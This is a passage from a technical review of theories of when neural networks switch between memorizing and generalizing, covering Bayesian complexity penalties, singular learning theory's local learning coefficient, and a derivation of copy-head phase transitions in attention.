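Wurgaft and colleagues predict that N* grows faster than linearly with D, for two reasons that can be separated in an example with α = β = 0.5. At high diversity, the table of tasks makes up most of the memorizing program, so doubling D doubles the program's length and multiplies the penalty by about 1.4. Because the outer exponent is 2, N* would double if the loss gap stayed the same, which is linear growth. But a larger mixture also narrows the loss gap. If doubling D cuts the gap by a quarter, N* rises by a further factor of 1.8, for a total of about 3.6. As the gap approaches zero, N* goes to infinity, and the network keeps generalizing however long it trains.

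They tested the prediction on the urn task, with a learning rate that decreased during training. Mixtures of up to 128 urns needed 100,000 training steps, while 256 urns needed 2 million and 512 needed 10 million. As predicted, the switch time grew faster than linearly with the number of urns. However, the last two observed points departed from the predicted curve, as progress towards memorization became slower than predicted. These points test the formula furthest from ordinary conditions, so the departure matters more than their small number suggests.

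Raventós and colleagues found that the time at which a small transformer came closest to ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, grew only as D^0.47, which is slower than linear. This earlier result need not contradict the prediction, which is about N*, the time at which the network is equally far from both predictors. A network can drift for a long time between its closest approach and N*. The theory doesn't cover the closest approach. In a pure blend, the weight on the memorizing predictor rises from the first step, so the network would be closest to ridge regression before any training. A real network has a later turning point only because it first has to learn to generalize.

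Researchers disagree about what happens at high task diversity. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the diversity threshold a network only gets closer to ridge regression. When they extended training of the small model from 500,000 to 2 million steps, the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the network's distance from ridge regression has to be compared with its distance from the memorizing predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network got closer to ridge regression but approached the memorizing predictor even faster, so its relative position kept shifting towards memorization.

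That reply is weaker than it may seem. If a network's outputs were an exact blend of the two predictors, moving closer to one would mean moving away from the other. Both distances can shrink only if the outputs also contain errors that come from neither predictor, and the relative position could shift partly because those errors disappear. The reply is still evidence of a drift, and it weakens the claim that the network only moves towards ridge regression. It remains unclear whether the drift would ever end in memorization, because a very late switch and no switch look the same in a run of ordinary length.

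### How abrupt the switch should be

The formula also determines how long the change takes. Writing c for the complexity penalty in nats, the log posterior odds at step N are c × [(N/N*)^(1−α) − 1]. As the memorizing predictor's weight goes from 1 to 99 per cent (log odds of −4.6 to +4.6), the number of training steps grows by a factor of

[(c + 4.6) / (c − 4.6)]^(1/(1−α)).

The values of c and α differ from one setting to another, so the figures below are only illustrations:

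| Complexity penalty c | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 2.7 | 7.3 | 144 |
| 50 nats | 1.20 | 1.45 | 2.5 |
| 500 nats | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

With a penalty of 10 nats, α = 0.5 and a switch at step 10,000, the memorizing predictor's weight would pass 1 per cent at about step 2,900 and 99 per cent at about step 21,000. Few people would call such a gradual rise a step. With a penalty of 500 nats, the change is abrupt for any of these values of α. Since the penalty grows with D, switches in more diverse mixtures should come later but be shorter relative to the training time before them.

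Wurgaft and colleagues report a rapid change near the crossing point. Their evidence is that the second derivative of the network's relative position, which measures how sharply the curve bends, was largest in magnitude near the predicted boundary. But they calculated it from S-shaped logistic curves they had fitted to the data, and every logistic curve bends most just before and just after its midpoint. The location of the bend therefore adds little evidence of a rapid change. The steepness of the fitted curves is more informative because it comes from the data.

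The curves also differ from the theory at their upper end. According to the formula, the weight on the memorizing predictor should approach 1 whenever that predictor has the lower loss. With a constant learning rate, some networks levelled off well below 1 and stayed at a mixture of strategies. Decreasing the learning rate brought them closer to the predicted path, but in regression this worked only after a short warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises to its full value. It worked after a warm-up of 500 steps and failed after 5,000. The formula includes neither the learning rate nor the warm-up length. An effect of these settings is the kind of result one would expect on a kinetic account, which explains the same transitions by how fast gradient training builds each strategy.

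### Wider networks memorize sooner

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the network's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Wider networks memorized more readily, so keeping them generalizing required a more diverse mixture. The fitted exponent β fell exponentially with width.

Small changes in β have large effects. If we ignore compression and the size of the generalizing program, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty for the table of 256 urns above from about 177 nats to about 59. With α = 0.5, the switch would then come about nine times earlier.

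Raventós and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The diversity threshold rose when they made their small transformer deeper or gave it larger internal representations, though larger representations made no difference to their bigger model. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. Both results make sense if complexity is penalized less in larger networks and more under stronger weight decay.

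Still, β comes from fitting the theory to networks that have already finished training, so the theory describes the effect of width without predicting it. Someone could fit β at a few widths, use the exponential trend to extrapolate to an untested width, and predict when that network will start to memorize.

### The start of training and other omissions

The theory's most serious gap is at the start of training. When N is zero, the log posterior odds equal minus the complexity penalty, so the generalizing predictor has almost all the weight. Taken literally, the theory implies that a network with random weights would already solve new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues recognize this and apply the theory only once the network's outputs are close to the best available blend of the two predictors. They set the cut-off by judgement at 20 per cent of the way from the smallest error to the largest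 for urns and classification, and 10 per cent for regression. Before that point, a network may be doing something much simpler, such as predicting the average target in every regression problem.

The theory therefore predicts when generalization gives way to memorization, but not when generalization first appears, which is the more important question for understanding how models acquire capabilities. Because the theory assigns the general strategy most of the probability from the outset, it cannot explain a delay like the one before induction heads form.

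Adding simpler predictors to the list would in principle solve this problem. A predictor that always gives the average has an even shorter program than ridge regression, so with a suitable penalty it would be favored first, and the others would replace it as evidence accumulates. The theory that Wurgaft and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 has only two predictors, but they expect a related extension to be straightforward. Park and colleagues identified four predictors on a task built from Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. Two use only the frequencies of single tokens and two use the frequencies of token pairs, and each kind has a memorizing and a generalizing form.

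The fits also use only sequences from the training tasks. Transience matters because the network gets worse on out-of-distribution sequences that it once predicted well. Wurgaft and colleagues show this decline in their networks but did not use the formula to predict it. If the outputs really are a blend, the blending weights fitted on the training tasks should also predict the network's errors on unfamiliar tasks without refitting.

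Another problem is that the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues treats the two strategies as separate. Each predictor has a fixed complexity whatever else the network has learned, and a gain for one is always a loss for the other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, 2025) reports that two competing strategies shared parts of their circuits. In that set-up, in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the strategy that eventually replaced it was slowly developing at the same time. If the strategies share parts, building one reduces the complexity that the other adds, so the complexity penalty changes during training.

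## The posterior over weights and singular learning theory

The compressed program length that Wurgaft and colleagues used is only a rough measure of complexity for a transformer. Singular learning theory instead derives the complexity penalty from the network's weights. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, notably in a 2009 book, for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. In these models, a solution is more probable if many nearby weight settings predict almost as well.

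### Counting the weights around a solution

Many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same predictions. If the network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, for example, the weights leading into that neuron can take any value without changing the predictions.

Such slack can make a solution much more probable. Suppose a network has 100 weights and a uniform prior over them. One solution requires every weight to lie in a window covering 1 per cent of its range. Another requires this of only 50 weights and leaves the rest free. The second solution occupies 100⁵⁰ times as much volume, so its log prior probability is about 230 nats higher.

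The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the required accuracy rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the solution's loss. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. Take a single weight w whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the weights within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times narrower and the second only ten times narrower. If the loss does not depend on w at all, the interval never shrinks and λ is 0.

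When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions to λ add up, so a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In a model with d weights and no slack, λ is d/2, so λ is half an effective parameter count. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* that λ doesn't measure steepness. For example, losses of w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, because the interval for 100w² is ten times narrower at every ε but shrinks at the same rate.

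### The free energy formula

Because the posterior contains the factor exp(−N L(w)), settings whose loss is much more than 1/N above the minimum contribute very little, and the volume that matters is roughly V(1/N), which is proportional to N^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm and adding the loss at the solution itself gives the two leading terms of Watanabe's formula:

F ≈ N L + λ log N.

The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of the region's total posterior probability before normalization, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

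With N = 10,000, the plausible values of the single weight above run from about −0.01 to 0.01 if the loss is w² and from about −0.1 to 0.1 if it is w⁴. The second range is ten times wider, a difference of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. This matches the formula, which gives (1/2 − 1/4) × log 10,000 ≈ 2.3.

Subtracting one solution's free energy from another's gives the log posterior odds of the more complex solution:

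log posterior odds = N ΔL − Δλ log N,

where ΔL is how much lower its loss is and Δλ is how much higher its coefficient is. This is almost the straight line gN − c, except that the penalty is no longer fixed. It grows with the logarithm of N, which is slower than the evidence, so the evidence eventually wins.

Suppose the simple solution has λ = 10, the complex one has λ = 50, and the complex one's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. The two are equally probable when 0.01N = 40 log N, which happens at about N = 42,600, where both sides equal about 426 nats. Near this crossing, the log odds of the complex solution rise by about 0.009 nats per example, so its probability goes from 1 to 99 per cent in about 1,000 examples. Halving the loss gap slightly more than doubles the number of examples needed to reach the crossing, to about 91,400.

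The formula omits smaller terms, including a constant that depends on each region's prior probability. If these terms favoured the simple solution by 50 nats in the example, the crossing would move from 42,600 to about 48,100.

The formula also rules out some transitions. If a new solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ than the old one, its free energy is lower at every N. A Bayesian learner would therefore prefer it from the start, unless the omitted terms reversed the comparison.

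### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network. Researchers estimate it by shaking the weights and seeing how much the loss rises. Starting from a checkpoint, a sampler repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill, adds random noise, and pulls them gently back towards the checkpoint. This pull acts as a tether. The estimate is

λ̂ = Nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint).

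The factor β sets how strongly the loss limits the noise, and it always appears multiplied by N. If Nβ is 100 and the loss is w², the sampled loss averages 0.005 above the minimum and the estimate is 0.5, the correct value. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the average is 0.0025 and the estimate is 0.25. Weights that can move further without increasing the loss much produce a lower estimate.

This argument assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, but a network partway through training usually hasn't reached one. The sampler can then find weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate. Suppose the loss is w² and the checkpoint is at w = 1. A sampler that reached the minimum would produce an estimate of 100 × (0.005 − 1) = −99.5, although λ can never be negative.

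Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by using a stronger pull toward the sampler's starting point, which keeps it from drifting away. They say it is an open problem why the method works away from minima, and suggest that it may be measuring the geometry of some function other than the loss. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. It diverges if the steps are too large, and doesn't converge in the time available if they are too small. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier in the same run.

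### A network small enough to calculate

The closest test of the formula is in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies an 18-parameter network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in its main solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. The pentagon represents only five of the inputs, while the hexagon represents all six.

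For these shapes, Chen and colleagues could derive λ and the loss mathematically. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free. The hexagon also has longer arrows and larger biases, and the prior gives more probability to small weights, which lowers the hexagon's log odds against the pentagon by another 2.75 nats. When the differences in loss, λ and prior are all included, the two shapes are equally probable at N = 601.

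They then sampled weights from the posterior at different values of N, using ten random datasets for each, and sorted the samples by shape. The majority changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. The prediction matches this result only if it includes the prior term. With λ log N alone, the predicted crossing would be at about 445, a quarter too low even in the case best suited to the theory.

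The probability model in the published derivation includes a factor of one half in front of the squared error, but the loss values used for the prediction do not. Including this factor would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300. The agreement is therefore convincing only if the sampler also omitted the factor, which does not match the description of the experiment.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way, on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. They started the runs near a four-cornered solution to make plateaus easier to see. The network changed shape in a minority of the 30 runs. In those runs, the loss fell in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The estimates were negative for some very simple solutions, though Chen and colleagues report that the order of the solutions was still right.

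The pentagon never turned into a hexagon during ordinary training, even though this was the clearest switch in the posterior. At N = 1,000 the posterior already favoured the hexagon, but trained networks stayed at simpler shapes. Chen and colleagues note that a Bayesian switch may have no counterpart in training if the two solutions are far apart or a region of high loss separates them.

They therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between those two solutions at some N. The switches they saw in training were consistent with this, except for two where the analysis was inconclusive. But the hypothesis concerns only which switches happen and in what direction, not the training step at which they should occur, so it doesn't explain their timing.

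### Dividing a training run into stages

Researchers cannot list a larger network's solutions in advance, so Hoogland and colleagues used λ̂ to look for them. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights on ordinary text, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights on the linear regression task. The language model had two attention layers and none of the MLP layers that most transformers have.

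They estimated λ at checkpoints throughout each run, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. The boundaries therefore mark pauses, and most of the change happens between them. Only afterwards did they look for what the networks had learned in each interval:

| Network | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
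| | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short phrases and uses position |
| | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Copy heads develop |
| | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads complete; in-context learning appears |
| | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| Regression transformer | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts the average, ignoring the examples |
| | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
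| | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Still worse on large inputs; many weights go to zero |
| | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The boundaries were fairly reproducible. Across five seeds, the first four intervals appeared in every language model, and all five intervals appeared in every regression transformer. In the language model, λ̂ distinguished changes that are hard to see in the loss curve. Standard measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression transformer.

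The boundaries still depend on the researcher's choices of checkpoint spacing, smoothing, whether to use a logarithmic time axis, and the threshold for calling the curve flat. A match between λ̂ and behaviour also does not show that geometry controls the timing, because when a network changes, it is likely to change in several ways at once.

The intervals with falling λ̂ are a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. While the copy heads developed, both the loss and λ̂ fell. According to the leading terms of the formula, the posterior should then have favored the later solution at every N, so the theory doesn't explain why the network didn't reach it sooner. The same is true of the third and fourth intervals of the regression run. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of network development do not account for these simplifications. The copy-head drop is small and λ̂ is only an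 estimate, so complexity might not really have fallen in that case, but the drop of 44.1 in the regression transformer is harder to dismiss.

Their claims became more cautious between versions. An earlier title said that loss landscape degeneracy (which λ measures) "drives" stagewise development, and the later title replaced "drives" with "and". The later version reports that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, calls this "suggestive evidence" of a link, and leaves the causal question to future work. The later wording fits the experiments better, because none of them changed the degeneracy while holding other things fixed to see whether the stages moved.

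### Applying the formula to transience

Transience is a good test because the two competing solutions are known. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 2.65 million weights on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. The number of tasks D ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run drew a new task every time. Each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller ones, so the researchers could compare every network on a shared task.

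Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, performance on new tasks improved and then declined during training. A statistical summary of the networks' outputs also showed their paths bending towards ridge regression before turning away. The summary was computed without either predictor and still recovered the contrast between them, but its two dimensions captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

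Carroll and colleagues explain these results by the same trade-off as Wurgaft and colleagues, but they measure complexity by λ. They expect the λ of memorizing to grow with D. With few tasks, memorizing should have a lower λ than ridge regression, and it also has a lower loss, so the network memorizes without first learning ridge regression. With more tasks, memorizing should have a higher λ, so the network learns ridge regression first.

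An estimate of λ from a trained network can reflect how simple it is to memorize a few items. Wurgaft and colleagues could account for this simplicity only by adjusting their program lengths.

The measurements partly support the explanation. As D grew, the loss gap narrowed and the estimated λ of networks that memorized their tasks rose, overtaking the value for ridge regression at about the task diversity where transience began. Beyond 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, although the explanation predicts further growth. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those networks memorized their tasks incompletely. If the levelling off is real, any further delay between 32 and 128 tasks must come from the narrowing loss gap.

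The test is also qualitative. Carroll and colleagues could estimate λ only for solutions that networks had reached by the end of training, so they had no estimate for memorization at high diversity. They assumed that the smaller terms in the formula cancel, although Chen and colleagues had found that such terms could move a crossing considerably. They also did not calculate the step at which any network should leave ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues, using three fitted parameters, made a prediction about timing that was easier to falsify.

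Here too, the formula implies that ridge regression must eventually be replaced by another solution for any finite number of tasks, but above the diversity threshold the networks never moved away from it. Carroll and colleagues give three possible reasons, which are limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between Bayesian and gradient learning, but do not settle on one.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, from January 2026, extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces loss with regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. The theory then predicts that complex policies with low regret will replace simple policies with high regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in steps as the estimated coefficient rose, much as loss had in the polygon experiments.

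### A prediction about individual training examples

If two solutions compete, training examples should affect each other differently while the posterior shifts from one solution to the other. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) derived this from the posterior in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They define the influence of one example on another in terms of the covariance of the two examples' losses across sampled weights. A positive covariance means that counting the first example slightly more in training would lower the loss on the second.

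When the posterior is split between solutions U and V, the covariance has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution. The other comes from the difference between the solutions:

p(1 − p) × (loss of the first example in U − its loss in V) × (loss of the second in U − its loss in V),

where p is the posterior probability of U. Suppose the two losses differ by 2 nats and 1 nat, in the same direction. When p is 0.5, this part equals 0.5. When p is 0.99, it is only about 0.02. Influence should therefore peak near the switch, and the peak should be largest for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. Influence can also change sign, because an example that helped under the old solution may hurt under the new one.

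Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when it had to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" hindered it from learning "sparrow". The influence of training examples peaked as each new distinction emerged.

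The researchers checked these estimates by retraining the network without particular examples, and the changes in loss followed a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only a short window of training, which did the most damage when the window covered the predicted peak. This is better evidence than the match between λ̂ and behaviour in language models, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

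However, the experiment gives little reason to prefer a Bayesian explanation, because the network's training dynamics also predict the peaks. The network is linear, so its dynamics have an exact solution, and Lee and colleagues derived the same rise and fall in influence from it. The Bayesian derivation also assumes a posterior spread over two solutions, whereas the estimator samples near a single checkpoint and may never reach the other solution. In language models, Lee and colleagues also report sudden changes in influence for tokens such as delimiters and repeated patterns, at times that line up with known stages.

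### Does the formula describe Bayesian learning at realistic N?

All of these applications assume that the formula is correct at least for an ideal Bayesian learner. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob argues that even there, the errors in the theory's estimates can be as large as the terms the formula keeps. One of his examples is modular addition, where a network adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If he is right, showing that gradient training resembles posterior sampling would not be enough to justify the predictions.

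A two-weight example shows how this failure can happen. Suppose the loss is w₁² + 0.000001w₂² and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The exact λ is 1, because both terms are quadratic. With N = 10,000, λ log N is 9.2 nats. But at that N, moving w₂ across its whole range changes the total loss by at most 0.01 nats, so w₂ is effectively unconstrained. Calculating the integral directly gives a penalty of 4.7 nats. The formula becomes accurate only when N is far above a million, and a large network could have many weights like w₂.

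Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula holds in the limit of large N, while analyzing a phase transition requires comparing solutions at a finite N, and that theory alone may not settle whether the comparison is valid. They therefore checked it by sampling the posterior directly. This works well for a model with 18 parameters, but nobody can do the same for a language model.

Another possible answer is that λ̂ does not measure the limit, because the sampler explores losses some distance above the checkpoint's. At those losses w₂ would be effectively free, and the estimate would be near the useful value of 1/2. The estimate could therefore be informative even where the exact λ is not. Carroll and colleagues also treat the Bayesian formula as a qualitative guide to an "as-yet-unknown principle" of network training, so their account depends less on the formula's exact form.

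This defence works only if the sampler explores weights at the right distance from the checkpoint. For a crossing at a given N, these are the weights that would be probable under a posterior based on N examples, so Nβ must be about as large as N. Hoogland and colleagues used an Nβ of 21.7 for their language model. At that setting, the total rise of about 58 in λ̂ means that the gap in loss between the sampled weights and the checkpoint grew by about 2.7 nats over the run, while training reduced the loss by only about 4.5 nats. The sampler therefore visited weights that predict far worse than the checkpoint, and a posterior based on millions of tokens would give such weights almost no probability. A much larger Nβ would bring the estimate closer to the theory, but Hoogland and colleagues found that it requires smaller steps, larger batches and longer sampling runs.

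## A Bayesian derivation of the copy head

For a simple enough network, researchers can calculate the most probable solution at each amount of data before training it, whereas singular learning theory measures the weights around a solution that training has already found. Lavie and colleagues did this calculation for the copy head, the first half of an induction head. They predicted how many training sequences a one-layer network needs before copying becomes its most probable behaviour, and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

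### The task and the network

Each training example is a sequence of length L, with each token chosen independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens. At each position, the network must output the previous token. The first position has no previous token, so its target is the last token in the sequence. For the sequence B D A C, the correct output is C B D A. The main experiments use L = 25 and V = 5.

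The network has one attention head. It turns each token into a vector, adds a vector for the position, and computes a score for every pair of positions. The scores determine the attention pattern, an L-by-L table of the weight each position puts on every position. The output is a linear function of the weighted mixture of vectors. To copy, the network has to concentrate the weight in each row on the position just before that row's own.

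Lavie and colleagues compare softmax attention, the standard kind, with linear attention, which theorists often study because the mathematics is easier. Softmax attention exponentiates the scores and rescales each row so that its weights add up to 1. Linear attention divides the scores by L and uses the results as weights, so they can be zero or negative.

### From weights to attention patterns

The derivation starts by giving every weight in the network an independent normal prior centered on zero, then averages over the weights one group at a time.

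The first group is the embedding, which produces the vectors for tokens and positions. In a very wide network, the similarity between two of these vectors is almost the same for any random choice of weights. It depends only on whether the two places hold the same token and whether they are the same position. With the similarities fixed, averaging over the attention weights gives a normal distribution over the attention scores. Averaging over the output weights then gives the probability of any set of outputs for a given attention pattern. Comparing those outputs with the correct ones gives a posterior over attention patterns that contains no individual weights.

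The negative logarithm of this posterior, which physicists call the action, is lowest for the most probable pattern. It has two main parts. The prior part grows with the size of the scores, so it favours patterns that need only small scores. The data part favours patterns that make the correct outputs probable, and its influence grows with the number of training sequences N. How much each sequence counts depends on how much noise the researchers choose to assume in the targets.

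A table of 25 by 25 weights is still too large to reason about. But the task treats all positions and all tokens alike, so Lavie and colleagues assume that the pattern is a mixture of two simple ones, which leaves only the strengths of the two to determine. In the uniform pattern, every position attends equally to all the others, which lets the network measure how common each token is in the sequence. In the copy pattern, every position attends only to its predecessor. In networks trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, mixtures of these two patterns accounted for nearly all of the learned attention.

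### Why softmax attention jumps

With softmax attention, one number is enough because the weights in a row add up to 1, so any weight the previous token gains comes from the others. If all scores are equal, the previous token gets 1/25 of the attention, or 4 per cent.

The prior penalizes the square of the gap between the previous token's score and the other tokens' scores. Raising the previous token's share of attention from 4 to 8 per cent requires a gap of about 0.7, which gives a penalty of about 0.5. A share of 50 per cent requires a gap of 3.2, with a penalty of about 10, and a share of 90 per cent requires a gap of 5.4, with a penalty of about 29. A little extra attention hardly improves the output, so the benefit from the data is small at first. It grows faster only once the previous token stands out from the other 24.

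This mismatch can create two separate minima. The figures below come from solving Lavie and colleagues' equation numerically for their main experiment, with all prior variances set to 1. At 276 sequences, raising attention from 6 to 11 per cent loses 0.94 under the prior and gains 0.88 from the data, so it makes the pattern less probable. Raising it from 11 to 19 per cent loses 1.79 and gains 1.84, a net gain of 0.05 that nearly offsets the earlier net loss of 0.06.

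The table shows the action relative to its value at 6 per cent attention, so negative numbers mean a more probable pattern:

| Training sequences | 6% on the previous token | 11% | 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
| 276 | 0 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.29 |

At 250 sequences, near-uniform attention has the lowest action. At 276, two patterns tie for the lowest action, with higher action between them. At 300, the action falls steadily as attention rises from 6 to 19 per cent. The posterior multiplies differences in action by 375 in this set-up before exponentiating, so even a difference of 0.29 amounts to about 110 nats. The most probable pattern therefore jumps from one minimum to the other without passing through the values between them, which is a first-order phase transition. Lavie and colleagues place this transition near 300 sequences, where the loss of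 their networks drops sharply.

The jump is large relative to what came before, but it doesn't produce a finished copy head. The same equation still gives the previous token a share of only about 36 per cent at 800 sequences. This fits the attention patterns of the trained networks, where copying first appears at 300 sequences and sharpens by 800.

### Why linear attention shifts gradually

When the scores in linear attention are zero, the weights are also zero, so the network makes no use of the sequence. Softmax attention is uniform when its scores are zero. A linear network therefore starts with an additional step to take, from no attention to uniform attention.

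It takes that step continuously. Reversing the sign of all the attention weights and all the output weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so a pattern of strength m has the same action as one of strength −m. Near zero, the action then has the form

S(m) = r m²/2 + u m⁴/4,

where u is positive and r falls as data accumulate. While r is positive, the minimum is at m = 0. Once r is negative, the minimum moves to m = ±√(−r/u), which starts at zero and grows. For illustration, take r = 1 − N/23 and u = 1. The best strength is 0 at 23 sequences, 0.21 at 24 and 0.55 at 30. The rise is steep, but no value is skipped, which makes it a second-order transition.

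After that, the network pools, meaning it attends to all positions equally and predicts from how often each token occurs in the sequence. The loss falls quickly and then plateaus. Copying becomes favourable much later. In the experiments, beyond about 400 sequences, the uniform strength declined while the copy strength rose, and the loss fell again, more slowly. Physicists call such a smooth change a crossover, and it is not a second transition because the two strengths are coupled. As soon as the network pools, the action also pulls the copy strength slightly away from zero, so there is no later point at which copying switches on.

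The published account gives two figures for the start of pooling with L = 25, V = 5 and the chosen noise. The formula gives a critical value of about 23 sequences, while the description of the trained networks gives about 100. Lavie and colleagues tested training sets of 20, 60 and 100 sequences and none between, so the experiment cannot locate the onset precisely, but in an appendix the attention becomes nonzero at about 20. The figure of 100 is best read as a size at which pooling is well established.

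### How the critical amount of data grows

For long sequences, the derivation gives three scaling laws. The data needed for softmax copying grow as L ln²L. For linear attention, the data needed for pooling grow as V², and the data needed for copying grow as L^(3/2) V^(1/2). The full formulas also contain smaller terms. With V = 5 and the noise per position held fixed, doubling the sequence length has these effects:

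| Change in behaviour | Scaling | L = 25 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax: jump to copying | L ln²L | 252 | 697 |
| Linear: start of pooling | V² | 23 | 26 |
| Linear: shift to copying | L^(3/2) V^(1/2) | 322 | 930 |

The softmax formula gives 252 because it is an approximation; the two minima are level at about 276. The pure scaling laws predict factors of 2.95, 1 and 2.83 for the doubling, and the full formulas give 2.8, 1.1 and 2.9.

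Lavie and colleagues say softmax improves on linear attention by a factor of about √(LV). That advantage applies to longer sequences, because the ln²L factor makes L ln²L rise faster than L^(3/2) until L is about 55. If V is much larger than ln²L, as it is for language models with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, the softmax formula itself grows as √V, and the advantage shrinks to roughly √L/ln L.

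All three thresholds are proportional to the assumed noise. In ordinary training, that noise corresponds to the strength of weight decay, so doubling the weight decay should double the number of sequences needed. The figure of 300 therefore depends on one set of choices and is not a general estimate of how much data a model needs to learn copying. Once those choices are made, the theory has no parameters left to fit to trained networks, so its predictions are easier to prove wrong than those of the three-parameter formula of Wurgaft and colleagues.

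### Comparison with trained networks

To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They trained each network first with Adam and then with Langevin updates, which combine gradient descent with weight decay and random noise. After enough Langevin updates, the weights become samples from the posterior.

The results of both methods closely matched the predicted strengths of uniform attention and copying. In further runs with other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, the loss changed roughly at the boundaries given by the formulas.

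For linear attention, the Adam runs fell into two clusters, one of which had stopped at a local minimum with a higher loss. Lavie and colleagues reported only the better cluster, which they selected by loss, not by agreement with the theory. They excluded the other runs because a posterior with any noise can eventually leave a local minimum, while training without noise can stay there indefinitely. However, the excluded runs are the ones in which training and the posterior disagree. The comparison shows that the theory describes the best solutions Adam finds, but not that Adam usually finds them.

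The posterior samples are not a fully independent check either, since each sampling run began where Adam had stopped. The starting point doesn't matter if a run is long enough, but a shorter run may never leave the minimum it started in. The sampler did explore somewhat, as its attention patterns spread out during the linear crossover, and up to a fifth of the pattern lay outside the two-number description.

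With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the best minimum, and no filtering was necessary. But the experiment hardly tests whether training can get past a barrier. According to the equation, two minima exist only between about 267 and 297 sequences. The experiment included only one size in that range, 275, where the two minima are almost equally deep. At the other sizes, there was only one minimum to find.

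### What the derivation leaves out

The theory describes fully trained networks at different dataset sizes, but a language model that receives new text at every step may never be fully trained in this sense.

The task also directly rewards copying, because the previous token is the correct answer. In a language model, the benefit of copying depends mainly on how far the second part of the induction head has developed, and the one-layer theory doesn't include that part. Lavie and colleagues give the general equations for several layers but solve only the single-layer case. They name a two-layer network as the natural next step, partly to learn whether the transition is of the same kind there.

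The derivation also simplifies the problem by using uniform, independent tokens. In real text, the current token and its neighbours help predict the next token, so a network can reduce its loss in many ways before it copies anything. The derivation also assumes a very wide network and strong noise, and the transitions are perfectly sharp only in a limit that real networks do not reach.

At least one other attention model has a threshold of this kind. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) analyses a layer that can relate tokens by their position or by their content. The layer relies on position when there is little data and switches to content above a critical amount, with a noticeable drop in error. Like the model of the copy task, this one has a single layer, and its threshold appears as the amount of data varies.

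### Does the jump come without warning?

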